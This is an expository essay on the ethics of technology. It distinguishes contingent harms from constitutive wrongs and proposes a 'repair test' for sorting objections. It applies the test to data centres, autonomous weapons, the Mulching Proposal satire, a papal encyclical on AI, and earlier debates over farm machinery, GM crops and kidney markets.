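# Contingent harms and constitutive wrongs in the ethics of technology

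## Harms, wrongs and practices

The ethics of technology distinguishes between contingent harms, which a better version of a technology would not cause, and constitutive wrongs, which are part of what people are doing with the technology and so remain however much it improves. Engineers may be able to meet an objection about a contingent harm, but when the objection is about a constitutive wrong, people have to either give up the activity or decide that something else matters more.

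Some objections to artificial intelligence seem to concern contingent harms, and others constitutive wrongs. People object that data centres use water, that a weapon may kill someone without a human having decided on that death, and that control of the most capable systems may give a few people great power over everyone else. These objections differ in size, though people disagree about which is the largest, and they also seem to differ in kind. Someone worried about a town's water supply wants the data centre to use less water or draw it from somewhere else, but a weapon that made fewer mistakes would not obviously satisfy someone who objects to leaving a killing to a machine.

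A poll can measure how concerned people are without identifying what kind of objection they have. AP-NORC's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,424 adults, found that 53% said they were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% in 2025, and that most were at least somewhat concerned about the possible effects of data centres on local water supplies. Someone who wants a different cooling system could answer "very concerned", and so could someone who thinks nobody should build data centres at all. Distinguishing these objections requires some vocabulary, most of which predates computing.

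### Harm

The leading account of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event harms someone overall exactly when that person is worse off overall than they would have been if the event had not happened. The comparison is with the possible world most like ours in which the event does not happen.

So the baseline is how the person would have fared without the event, which may differ from how she was faring before it. Suppose a patient will die without a certain drug, and a thief steals it from a friend who is bringing it to her. The thief never touches the patient or takes anything she already had, but Hanna points out that he still harms her, because she would have lived without the theft. Whether an event harms someone therefore depends on what the alternatives were, which is a question of fact and can change.

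Calling something a harm does not imply that it is wrong. Hanna, following the philosopher Ben Bradley, warns against "moralizing" harm, the habit of seeing harm more readily where we already see wrongdoing. A boulder that rolls onto a hiker by itself harms her just as much as one that somebody pushed. A person who uses justified force in self-defence still harms the attacker.

Bradley raises a problem for the account with an example in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him, though to Bradley it seems that Batman merely failed to give him a present. Hanna accepts the implication, at least where Batman really would have handed the clubs over. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin a little by blocking the gift, and did so only through Batman's change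 of mind, so if one of them harmed Robin, both did. Those who reject this conclusion can require a loss to reach a certain size before it counts as a harm.

Preemption is the harder problem. If a second culprit stood ready to do the same damage, the victim would have been no better off without the first, so the counterfactual account appears to imply that the first did no harm. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, reports that this problem has led some philosophers to suggest abandoning the account, and perhaps the notion of harm too, though he defends a repaired version. "If we hadn't done it, a competitor would have" is a familiar defence in industry, and the simple version of the account makes that defence too easy. Even so, counterfactual accounts remain dominant, according to Adam Wingårdh, a critic whose new paper is the subject of LSE's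 *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). In ordinary cases, where no second culprit is waiting, the simple version works well enough.

### Wrongs without harm, and harms without wrong

A wrong is the breach of a duty that one person owes to another. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, describes this as the relational form of wrong, in which one agent wrongs another. A boulder cannot wrong anyone because it has no duties.

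Harm and wrong usually occur together. A burglar who takes your television leaves you worse off and also breaches a duty to you. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives a much-discussed example of a wrong without a harm. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home with keys that don't damage the lock and takes a nap in your bed. He brings lint-free pyjamas and a hairnet, he weighs too little to wear out the mattress, and you never learn of his visit. Your life goes exactly as it would have gone if he had stayed at home, so on the counterfactual account he has not harmed you, but nearly everyone thinks he has wronged you.

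Ripstein used the case against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the doctrine that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. He argued that the principle, read narrowly, does not cover a familiar class of wrongs that most liberals would want the law to prohibit. He proposed replacing it with a "sovereignty principle" based on each person's independence from the choices of others.

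It is clearer that the nap is a wrong than why it is one. Perhaps it does set back your interest in controlling who uses your bed. Healey has some sympathy with this reply, but doubts that our confidence that such acts are wrong depends on finding an interest they damage. To explain such cases, the philosopher David Owens posits a special interest in its being the case that others wrong you if they use your things without permission. Healey objects that this explains nothing. Suppose Sally accuses a singer of wronging a man on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because the man has an "interest" in the singer not singing it. Until Sally shows how the song could make the man's life go worse, she has only repeated the accusation.

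Healey himself suggests that interests help determine which principles we should follow, rather than directly determining whether a particular act is wrong. He illustrates this with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. You could reasonably reject a principle that let strangers use your bed whenever they liked, because you have interests in privacy and autonomy. You are therefore entitled to expect strangers to keep out, and one who comes in wrongs you whether or not that particular visit harms you.

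Ripstein later gave a different explanation in his book *Private Wrongs* (2016). He argued that you have authority over your person and your property, so you are entitled to decide what others may do with them. Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, agrees that an owner's decision can bind other people even when it is foolish. He also asks what justifies a system that grants so much authority, and thinks a case can be made that people on the whole treat things better under liberal property rights than they would under the alternatives.

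On any of these views, the stranger's precautions do not address your complaint, which is that he was there without asking. They dealt with the dirt, the broken lock and the wear on the mattress. Even if we say the nap set back your interest in control, the loss of control came with the act itself, and tidiness could not have reduced it.

Harm without wrong is much more common. Suppose a baker opens a shop across the road from an older bakery, makes better bread at a fair price and draws away half its customers. The older bakery's owner is worse off than if he had stayed away, perhaps ruinously so. He has harmed her but not wronged her, because he had no duty to keep out of the trade. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill observes that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from the loss of others. He holds that the disappointed competitors have no legal or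 moral right to be spared that loss, unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. If the new baker had falsely claimed that there were rats in his rival's flour, he would have wronged her, even if her takings had fallen by the same amount. Mill also observes that such conflicts often come from bad social institutions and last only as long as those institutions do, though some would arise under any institutions.

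None of this implies that harmless wrongs are grave or that harms without wrongs are slight. Losing a livelihood to an honest competitor is far worse for the person affected than an undetected nap. And as Healey notes, the victim of a serious wrong usually also loses something weighty, which is plausibly the main reason we care about such wrongs. The nap is a useful example because, unusually, it lacks the harm that normally comes with a wrong, so we can see whether anything remains.

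### Weighing an objection

An act can wrong someone and still be permissible. A pro tanto consideration counts against an act to some extent, though other reasons may outweigh it. An all-things-considered judgment takes every reason into account. Peter Vallentyne, in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, gives the example of shooting an innocent bystander in the leg to save a million lives. The shot infringes her right, though few people would say the shooter should let the million die. By contrast, Vallentyne holds that shooting an attacker in the leg does not wrong him at all when nothing else will stop him from wrongly killing you. Both shots may be permissible, but only the bystander seems to be owed an apology, and probably payment of her medical bills.

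Writers use the word "wrong" in two ways, which causes a good deal of confusion. Some call an act wrong only if it is impermissible all things considered. Others follow *Harm Principles*, where an act can be wrong but justified, and therefore permissible. The second usage is more convenient for arguing about technology, because it lets a critic say that something wrongs people without settling whether it should stop. Harm can also be pro tanto. A surgeon's incision is bad for the patient in one respect, even though the operation as a whole leaves her better off. The counterfactual definition above is of overall harm.

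Two families of ethical theory disagree about how much a wrong matters, and whether it matters at all apart from its effects. Consequentialists hold that an act is right or wrong ultimately because of how good or bad the results are. Some apply this standard to each act, while others apply it to general rules or institutions and then judge acts by those.

Deontologists hold that people have duties that limit what they may do to one another, even for the sake of a better result. Many allow exceptions when enough is at stake, as in the case of the million lives, so the two camps often reach the same verdict for different reasons.

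Consequentialists and deontologists judge a stranger's nap in your bed differently. A consequentialist who looks only at that one afternoon will find nothing bad in it, but she can still condemn a general permission for strangers to use each other's beds, since people living under it would bolt their doors and sleep badly. A deontologist can condemn the single nap without considering a general permission. Healey thinks the puzzle about harmless wrongs itself depends on a consequentialist assumption, that an act can wrong you only if it sets back some interest of yours, though he does not claim that every consequentialist has to accept it.

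### Devices, uses and practices

The consequentialist's move from the single nap to the general permission has a well-known precedent in Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), which distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying a particular action that falls under it. Rawls used the distinction to defend utilitarianism, the most familiar consequentialist theory, against standard objections about punishment and promising. A judge justifies sending a thief to prison by citing the law and the verdict, while a legislator has to justify having prisons at all by what they achieve, so an argument that works for one may not work for the other.

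Objections divide in the same way, except that where technology is involved, people can also object to the device itself. Somebody may object to a camera because it overheats or its battery leaks. They may object to a particular use of it, as when a stranger photographs a widow close up at a graveside and she minds. The photographer has behaved badly, but it does not follow that anything is wrong with cameras or with photography at funerals. Or they may object to covert surveillance, the practice of watching people without their knowledge in order to learn what they would not willingly show. An objection to the practice applies to every instance of it, including those that use a microphone or a hole in the wall instead of a camera.

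A practice in this sense is a kind of activity, and what identifies it is its aim together with the type of act through which people pursue that aim. Neither will do alone. A reporter who puts a direct question to a minister may want the same information as a rival who bugs his office, but she is not engaged in covert surveillance. A wildlife photographer sits hidden for hours behind a long lens, much as a spy might, and what she is after is a picture of a kingfisher. Equipment does not come into it. A private detective who buys a better camera carries on with the same practice, while one who starts telling people that he is filming them, and stops if they object, has taken up a different one. (Rawls used the word more narrowly, for activities that a system of rules defines, as the rules of chess define chess. Covert surveillance has no rulebook.)

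Aiming an objection at the wrong one of these causes problems, as Mill saw when he discussed the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he thought, it would be right to prohibit making and selling it. But people also want it for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would affect them too. He suggested that the law might instead require sellers to keep a register of each buyer's name and address, the exact quantity sold and the purpose the buyer gave. This would hardly trouble an honest customer and would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

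Objections to practices can be pro tanto, like any others. Police officers who secretly film a suspected kidnapper's house are conducting covert surveillance, and most people would want them to go ahead. If the suspect is guilty, one might say that he is like Vallentyne's attacker and has no complaint. The neighbours, whom the same camera records as they come and go, are more like the bystander.

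## How to test whether better technology would answer an objection

Police officers who secretly film a street to catch a kidnapper may keep the footage for years. A neighbour who finds out might object to how long they keep it, or to being filmed in secret at all. If the officers began deleting each day's footage at midnight, they would answer her complaint about storage, but her complaint about secrecy would be just as strong.

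A feature of a practice is contingent if some achievable version of the practice lacks it. Officers who delete their footage every night are still conducting covert surveillance, so keeping footage for years is a contingent feature of covert surveillance. A version is achievable if people could bring it about under present conditions, at a cost that would not end the practice. A harm is therefore still contingent if an operator could remove it but won't pay to do so.

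A feature is constitutive of a practice if nothing without it would count as that practice. A constitutive wrong must also be wrong because of that feature. Secrecy meets both conditions in covert surveillance. An officer who knocks on every door to explain the camera is no longer conducting covert surveillance, and the secrecy is why the neighbour has a complaint.

### What a practice always involves

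The further condition is needed because a feature can always be present in a practice and have nothing to do with why the practice is wrong. Covert surveillance always takes time, for example, but taking time is not what makes it covert surveillance and does not wrong anyone.

When Kit Fine published *Essence and Modality* (1994), many philosophers held that a property is essential to a thing just in case the thing must have it, or must have it if the thing exists. Fine agreed that a thing must have its essential properties, but argued that a thing can have a property necessarily without that property being part of what the thing is.

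His best-known example concerns Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. On the standard view of sets, if Socrates exists, that set must exist too, and he must belong to it. The view Fine was attacking therefore implies that belonging to the set is essential to Socrates. Yet nobody needs to know about sets to understand what Socrates is. The set, by contrast, is the set it is because Socrates is its member. We cannot capture this difference by describing only what must be so, since neither Socrates nor the set can exist without the other. Fine also points out that Socrates must be distinct from the Eiffel Tower, though nothing in his nature connects him with it.

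Fine argues that necessity is "insensitive to source". A statement about several things may be necessary because of the nature of only one of them, and we cannot tell which one just from knowing that the statement is necessary. He compares this to trying to work out what one person believes from a list of everything that anyone in her community believes.

Two neighbours may agree that covert surveillance always involves both watching and hiding, but disagree about whether the watching or the hiding wrongs them. A sign on the lamp-post announcing the camera would satisfy the neighbour who objects to the hiding, but the one who objects to the watching would still want the camera taken down.

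The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* distinguishes two senses of "essential", what a thing must have and what the thing is, and reports that the second, which is Fine's, now dominates in analytic metaphysics. Fine's examples mostly concern individual things, while a practice is a kind of activity with many instances. *Generic Essence* argues that philosophers have neglected the essence of kinds, and that we cannot explain it through the essence of individual objects or through necessity.

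Timothy Williamson, in *Essences, Heuristics, and Metaphysical Illusions*, replies to Fine's argument with an example from arithmetic. If we think of the numbers as built up from 0 by repeatedly adding 1, it seems essential to 8 that it is 7 + 1, because 8 is built from 7, but not that it is 9 − 1, because 9 comes later. But "7 + 1" and "9 − 1" both simply refer to the number 8. If it is essential to 8 that it is 8, it is also essential to 8 that it is 9 − 1, even though that sounds wrong. Williamson thinks that a quick and usually reliable habit of thought misleads us about 8, and that our verdict about Socrates comes from the same habit. He grants that Fine's position is intelligible, but thinks these intuitions are too unreliable to support it.

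This dispute has limited bearing on technology because it concerns features that a thing could not possibly lack. Most of what accompanies a technology is contingent, depending for example on the machines people happen to have. Someone who sides with Williamson can also still require that a wrong be wrong because of the feature, though they may want a fuller account of what "because" means.

Before the 1840s, surgeons could not amputate a leg without causing agony. Once they had ether, they could amputate painlessly, which made it obvious that pain was never part of what amputation is. On Fine's view and on Williamson's, pain was inessential to amputation even when patients could not avoid it, because a painless amputation was possible before anyone knew how to perform one.

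His pain was inseparable in practice from the operation. Such a harm is not part of what the practice is, but no version achievable under present conditions avoids it. For now, much as with a constitutive harm, people can either put up with it or do without the practice. An invention may later let them have the practice without the harm. The harm then becomes contingent, though the practice itself has not changed, as happened with the pain of amputation.

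### The repair test

The definitions suggest a procedure for sorting objections, which we can call the repair test. The question is whether an objection would still stand if the technology worked perfectly and the practice stayed the same. There are four steps:

1. Name the practice, by its aim and type of act.
2. Name the feature that the objection is about.
3. Imagine that perfect engineering has removed that feature while people carry on with the practice.
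4. Ask whether the person who complained still has a complaint.

Suppose a landlord hides a microphone in a tenant's kitchen to find out whether she plans to move. She finds it and objects that the wiring could start a fire, that anybody could hack the recordings, and that the transcription software makes mistakes, so the landlord believes she said things she never said. Perfect engineering would fix all of these problems, but the landlord would still be recording her in her kitchen without her consent.

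The tenant also objects that her landlord listens to her at home without her knowledge. We can't complete the third step for this objection, because no engineer could remove that feature while the landlord went on bugging her kitchen. A microphone that let him hear nothing would not be a bug. She objects to the bugging itself, so if she is right that it wrongs her, the wrong is constitutive.

Sometimes the complaint remains even when we imagine the feature gone. The tenant may say she is worried about hackers, but find that she is just as angry after hearing that nobody could ever break the encryption. She has then named the wrong feature, and we have to go back to the second step. Likewise, the stranger who napped in your bed in lint-free pyjamas had removed features your objection didn't depend on.

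If the complaint would lapse with perfect engineering, the objection was not to anything constitutive. But perfect engineering may not be achievable, so we still have to ask whether anybody can actually make the repair. If somebody can, the harm is contingent; otherwise it is inseparable from the technology in practice. It would be a mistake to tell people living with a harm that it is "only" contingent because somebody can imagine a machine without it.

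The fourth step is to decide whether the tenant would still have a complaint, which is different from whether she would keep complaining. She might keep complaining because she doesn't believe the landlord's assurances, or stop because she is tired of arguing. This makes the test hard to run as an opinion poll. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, tried to measure principled opposition to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Respondents said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable.

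Someone could agree with all three statements because she expects the weapons to kill the wrong people. *Beyond Killer Robots* acknowledges that studying opposition that depends on outcomes would require questions that vary the weapons' expected performance, legality or harm to civilians. Such questions would in effect be the repair test. For example, a researcher could ask whether she would still object if the weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

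The answer also depends a good deal on how the activity is described in the first step. The landlord might say that he is only "keeping an eye on his property". He could do that without listening to anyone, so the listening would seem removable. His description is easy to reject because it leaves out why he installed the microphone, but in other cases people can fairly describe an activity in more than one way and get different answers.

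### Two distinctions in one

Contingent harms differ from constitutive wrongs in two independent ways. One distinction is between harms and wrongs, and the other is between what is contingent and what is constitutive. This gives four possible combinations, but people who argue about technology tend to forget contingent wrongs and constitutive harms.

| | Contingent | Constitutive |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Water that a data centre draws in a dry basin | The injury that any weapon inflicts |
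| **Wrong** | A classifier biased against one group | Killing without a human decision, as its critics see it |

If a data centre in a dry basin takes water that farms downstream would have used, the farmers are worse off than they would have been. The operator might build somewhere wetter or cool the machines differently, and would be running a data centre all the same. (If the farmers had a right to that water, the operator has wronged them as well, and the case belongs in the lower row too.)

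Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to separate good loan risks from bad ones. The classifier turns down sound applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally sound applicants from another. The bank owes applicants equal consideration, so it wrongs those it rejects because of this bias. It may wrong even an applicant whom every other bank would have refused. But better data might remove the bias while the bank went on deciding loans by prediction. So even when the use of a technology really wrongs people, ending the wrong may not require abolishing the technology.

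Weapons show that a harm which better technology cannot remove is not necessarily a wrong. An attack fails if it leaves everyone it hits as well off as they would otherwise have been, so injury is part of what attacking people with weapons is, and no engineer can remove it. But gravely harming someone in self-defence need not wrong them, and those who think some wars are just say something similar about soldiers. A pacifist therefore needs a further argument that the injury is a wrong.

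Killing without a human decision is in the last cell only "as its critics see it", because the repair test shows what an objection is about, not whether it is sound. Someone who thinks a machine choosing the target is no worse than a soldier choosing it may leave the cell empty.

Better technology would answer some objections to autonomous weapons but not others. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a talk at a Red Cross conference, traces the horror of these weapons to three things: machines having their own ideas about whom to harm, humans having no role in the decision, and machines not knowing enough to decide accurately. A more accurate machine would answer the worry about knowledge, but not the objection that no human made the decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross also separates objections that depend on the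 limits of the technology from those that do not.

### The mulching machine

In *A Mulching Proposal*, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) imagine a company called Logan-Nolan Industries that turns old people into a nutritious slurry, which relieves both food shortages and population ageing. At first it uses volunteers and pays their families. When it runs short of volunteers, it builds an algorithm that searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, then uses photographs to pick out those who look older than 60. Drones take them to a processing centre.

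The paper is a satire, written as a report by well-meaning researchers whom the company has asked for help. They apply a popular standard for ethical algorithms, that a system should be fair, accountable and transparent. In their audit of 900 images, the algorithm marks 44.6% of white cisgender men for mulching, but only 0.7% of non-binary Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. After the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, the rates for all thirty combinations of race and gender lie between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6%, so the company has made the algorithm fairer by marking more people from other groups for mulching.

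To make the system accountable, the researchers have the drone give each person ten seconds to say there has been a mistake, which prompts a human operator to review the decision. Relatives receive the serial numbers of any food that contains their grandmother and have 30 days to appeal. The company will supply a replacement old person of equal or greater wholesomeness at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision and the person's scores, and members of the public can upload their own photographs to a website to see how they would score.

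Each of these changes fixes a real fault. The practice, though, is killing old people to make food out of them. Suppose we first name bias as the feature we object to. The engineers remove it, and a woman seized by a drone still has a complaint. We return to the second step and try the lack of an appeal, then the secrecy, with the same result. Eventually we name the killing, which no engineer can remove while keeping a mulching programme running. In their discussion, Keyes and colleagues briefly drop the satire and observe that their approach treats moral problems as problems of implementation, when sometimes the trouble is that "they're making people into sausage".

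They add that one might oppose any such machine "whether it is driven by an algorithm or a human". That suggests a check, which is to imagine the same practice without the technology. Mulching would be no better if clerks with card indexes chose the victims, so the objection is not to algorithms. With autonomous weapons, by contrast, many critics want to put a human back in charge of each decision. A wrong can be constitutive of a practice that uses a technology without being caused by the technology.

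The volunteers are a harder case. When the company replaced them with people seized by drones, it changed its practice as well as its equipment. Someone who thinks the volunteers had nothing to complain about must think the wrong is killing people without their consent. Someone who finds the volunteer scheme nearly as bad presumably thinks it is also wrong to turn people into food, or to pay poor families for it. The repair test does not settle who is right, but it shows that they object to different practices.

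Fairness, appeals and openness matter a great deal to someone applying for a loan, because there is usually nothing wrong with deciding who gets a loan. The satire criticizes using them to answer an objection to the practice itself. Its example is an easy case, because people can see that mulching is murder without the four-step procedure.

Seven years later, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) updated the satire to target pluralistic alignment, research that tries to make AI systems reflect the differing values of many communities. A fictional product called ValueMulch lets each community set its own rules for choosing whom to mulch, with ready-made options such as "Dignity-First Mulching". "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill," says one satisfied resident. In the paper's figures, the share of each group mulched comes within four percentage points of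 the share the community wanted.

The one value ValueMulch cannot accommodate is opposition to mulching. The company worries that in a community that does not believe in mulching, the system might align itself with that belief and mulch nobody, an outcome "which we never want". A version that respected this preference would no longer be a mulching system, so the killing is constitutive. In a serious footnote, Hong and colleagues say they are not arguing that all alignment work is evil, but that if treating values as a technical problem allows systems to do harm, then treating them that way may not be enough.

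### Water, power and weapons in an encyclical

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), responds to several objections to AI in different ways. In section 101, it responds to AI's use of water and energy by calling for more sustainable technology. That is the right sort of response to a contingent harm, because if engineers could run the same systems on very little water and power, this objection would no longer apply, and nobody would have had to give up AI.

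He responds differently in section 107, where he writes that a more moral AI "is not enough" if only a few people decide what its morality is (quoted in Cusimano Love, 2026, *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*). Even if engineers could make an AI system follow a given morality without error, the people who had no say in choosing that morality would have the same complaint. Their complaint might even be stronger, since the system would carry out the choices of the few more accurately.

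It is less clear which practice the wrong is constitutive of. If the practice is a small group deciding what morality everyone's AI will follow, then having only a few people decide is part of the practice. If the practice is building AI, it isn't, because a company could build AI under rules that many people had helped to set. Leo seems to have the narrower practice in mind. Cusimano Love reports that Leo says in section 110 that AI needs to be freed from monopolistic control and opened to debate, and that this does not mean rejecting technology. So an objection that engineers can't answer can still have a remedy, in this case a political one, that leaves the technology in use.

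ValueMulch shows the limit of letting more people decide. Doing so would answer the complaint that only a few people decide, but not a complaint about what they are deciding to do.

Leo does make that kind of objection to weapons. "It is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems," he writes in section 198, which Aleteia's *The Pope Says Just War Theory Is Over* (2026) quotes. The sentence makes no exception for systems that decide well, so the objection would still apply to a weapon that never hit the wrong person, because that weapon would still be choosing whom to kill. According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), Leo and his predecessor Francis have both argued that surrendering lethal decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity, and Francis said in 2024 that "no machine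 should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

In the next sentence of section 198, Leo writes that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable. We can see that this is a different objection by imagining war without the technology. Having soldiers fight entirely by hand would not make a war acceptable, so Leo is objecting here to war itself.

The rest of Leo's case, in sections 197 to 200, relies partly on contingent reasons. He says AI can bring about conflict more quickly and make it more impersonal, "lowering the threshold for resorting to violence". This effect is contingent because it depends on how governments behave once they have such weapons. This objection is awkward for the repair test because better engineering might make the problem worse. A government that can attack without risking its own soldiers may be more willing to attack. A treaty seems more likely to help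 than a better weapon, and one of the three requirements Leo sets out in section 200 is a shared international framework to curb the AI arms race.

His other two requirements in section 200 are that people must be able to trace responsibility for what a weapon does back to human decisions, and that the use of force must remain under human control. He writes that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", and the repair test gives a different result for each adjective. Engineers might one day make a targeting system that is no longer opaque, because an officer could inspect its every step, but it would still be automated.

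Some of this is the ordinary reasoning of just war theory, the tradition that sets conditions for when and how people may fight. Leo calls that theory "outdated" in section 192, but he uses its criteria himself when he discusses AI weapons, as Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* and the Catholic philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser point out. Criteria such as last resort and proportionality depend on the facts, so a conclusion based on them can change if the facts change.

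Leo can consistently give both kinds of reason, but readers who agree with him may be relying on different ones. If countries with autonomous weapons were no quicker to go to war, he would lose one of his arguments but could keep his prohibition. Someone who opposed the weapons only because they make war more likely would have to reconsider their position.

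## Earlier forms of the distinction: machines, genes, markets and speech

Before the debate over autonomous weapons, people arguing about farm machinery, modified crops, kidney sales and hate speech also had to ask which objections would no longer apply if the technology or practice were improved. Philosophers and political theorists drew distinctions in these debates that resemble the one between contingent harms and constitutive wrongs, though none matches it exactly.

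### Machines

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described two ways a technology can be political. The way people design or arrange a device may shift power from one group to another, and a different design could have had different effects. Or a technology may require a particular political order however people design it.

Winner's example of the tomato harvester shows how much can depend on design. Researchers at the University of California began developing the machine in the late 1940s. It passes once down a row, cutting the plants and shaking the fruit loose. The shaking damaged ordinary tomatoes, so the researchers bred tougher ones that didn't taste as good. Each harvester cost more than $50,000, so it suited large farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, even as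 production rose. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner thought this happened because researchers and large growers kept meeting each other's needs, which repeatedly benefited the same people, and not because anyone had plotted it.

The small growers and the pickers had different complaints. A small grower could have asked for a cheaper machine, or one that several farms could share. But no redesign would have given the pickers their work back, because a harvester is meant to replace pickers. The pickers' loss was a constitutive harm, though the growers who used the harvester may not have wronged them, any more than the new baker wrongs the owner of the older bakery.

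The atomic bomb was Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a particular political order. He argued that it is so deadly that any country that has one must keep it under a rigid, centralised chain of command, whatever its form of government. A democracy with nuclear weapons therefore has to run a small authoritarian system and try to stop its habits from spreading to the rest of the state.

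He distinguished this claim from a weaker one, that a technology is strongly compatible with a certain order without requiring it. Enthusiasts for solar power said it suited a decentralised, democratic society, since households and villages could run their own equipment. They may have been right, but a single company could also cover a desert with panels and sell electricity to everyone.

In the preface to the second edition of *The whale and the reactor*, Winner (2020) recalls that many social scientists dismissed his question as a blunder. They saw no sense in looking for politics inside material things when there were class struggles and elections to study. This objection has some merit in the case of the harvester, since one could blame the university's priorities instead of the machine. It is less convincing in the case of the bomb, because whichever class or party was in power, somebody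 would have to make sure that a junior officer couldn't launch one on his own.

What a technology requires may not be part of what it is. People need a chain of command to keep a nuclear weapon without disaster, so in the terms used here the two are inseparable in practice. But a village that kept a bomb in the town hall and voted every week on whether to use it would still have a nuclear weapon, however reckless that would be. Someone who calls a technology "inherently" authoritarian may mean that it requires authoritarian control in practice, or that authoritarians find it convenient. Either claim could be true without the technology being authoritarian by definition.

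### Genes

Opponents of genetically modified crops raised two sorts of objection. Comstock (2001) complains in *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods* that people often confused them. Extrinsic objections concern the expected results, such as a loss of crop diversity or a wider gap between rich and poor farmers. Intrinsic objections hold that the process of making these organisms is wrong in itself. *Ethical Evaluation of New Technologies* defines intrinsic objections more generally, as claims that developing and using a technology is inherently wrong, regardless of the results.

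Nearly all the intrinsic objections amounted to the claim that genetic engineering is unnatural. Comstock collected fourteen defences of this claim and reduced them to four: that genetic engineers play God, that they invent world-changing technology, that they cross species boundaries, and that they turn life into a commodity.

He was an evangelical Christian who chaired his local church's council, and he pointed out that many believers think God wants people to use their creative powers, including in science. Farming was also a world-changing technology that gave people powers nobody had had before, and few of us wish the first farmers had gone on hunting and gathering. He thought biologists had found the boundaries between species to be fairly fluid. The rules in Jewish law against mixing kinds would not bind everybody, and Orthodox rabbis had accepted cheese made with chymosin from a genetically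 modified source, which by then was used in 70% of the cheese produced in the United States. And people had been buying and selling ordinary wheat and pigs for centuries.

Appeals to unnaturalness fared badly mainly because of comparisons like these. The critic objects to a feature of genetic engineering, and Comstock finds the same feature in something the critic accepts. The critics' arguments had once persuaded him. Twelve years earlier he had written "The Case Against bGH", which he was told was among the first papers by a philosopher to oppose agricultural biotechnology on explicitly ethical grounds. He says the weakness of the intrinsic objections was one reason he changed his mind.

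A critic can escape such a comparison by objecting to both things. Someone who thinks it is wrong to sell pigs at all can consistently object to selling a modified one. Comstock mentions the bioethicist Leon Kass, who thinks we have already gone too far in treating nature as a machine. But this makes the objection much more demanding, and few people who opposed modified wheat wanted farmers to stop selling the ordinary kind.

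Suppose a researcher puts a fish gene into a tomato to help it survive frost, and someone objects to moving genes between species. Better laboratory methods would not answer the objection, because any version of the project would do that. The objection therefore survives the repair test, but the objector has not given a reason to think that moving the gene breaches a duty to anyone.

Comstock also thought that a sound intrinsic objection would justify a permanent ban, while extrinsic objections could not by themselves justify even a moratorium, since the harms might prove small or the benefits greater. Both claims are hasty. A government could forbid commercial planting while scientists continued field trials. If the trials showed that a crop ruined the soil and nobody knew how to prevent it, that would be a strong reason for a ban, whether or not the crop was unnatural. A practice can also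 be wrong in itself but not seriously enough to justify a ban.

The weakness of the intrinsic objections doesn't mean that governments should ignore them, although some critics also argue that they should because the objections are more or less religious. Requiring a label on modified food lets people avoid it without the government having to decide whether they are right to avoid it.

### Markets

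Sandel (1998), in *What Money Can't Buy*, uses the case of a starving peasant who sells a kidney to feed his family to separate two objections to markets. The objection from coercion is that although the peasant agreed to the sale, poverty in effect forced him to. Sandel's 2012 book of the same title treats this as an objection about fairness. The objection from corruption is that buying and selling degrades certain goods, and the human body may be one of them.

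Sandel tells these objections apart by imagining a society without severe inequality or desperate need. The objection from coercion would no longer apply there, but if selling a kidney degrades the body, it would still be wrong "for rich and poor alike". This is close to the repair test, except that Sandel imagines fixing the society around the market rather than fixing a machine.

Fairness can also be a reason to allow a market. A Cato Institute review of the 2012 book points out that a market in the right to raise children would move money from rich adopters to poor parents.

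Sandel treats corruption as a consideration that others may outweigh. His example is Thomas Hicks, a doctor in a small Georgia town who sold some 200 babies between 1951 and 1965, when abortion was illegal. Hicks also performed abortions, and sometimes persuaded women seeking one to have the baby instead. Sandel says one can argue that placing an unwanted child with loving parents, and avoiding an abortion, outweighed the wrong of selling the child. He also says that a sale may be morally objectionable even though the law should allow it.

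In the best-known reply, *Markets without Limits*, Brennan and Jaworski hold that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. In an extract published by FEE, *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money* (2015), they accept that some sales are wrong. Nobody should sell nuclear weapons, because nobody should have them. Other limits are incidental. If Kevin promises Jane that he won't sell any of his vintage cameras and then sells one, he does wrong, but only because he promised. Brennan and Jaworski compare their opponents to someone who writes a book on the moral limits of hats because it is wrong to lie, cheat or steal while wearing one.

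They also compare a market to a guitar amplifier that sounds good only on certain settings. The settings include who may take part, how they pay and how much (Silver 2021, *Markets Within the Limit of Feasibility*). To show that a kidney market is inherently wrong, a critic would have to show that it is wrong on every possible setting.

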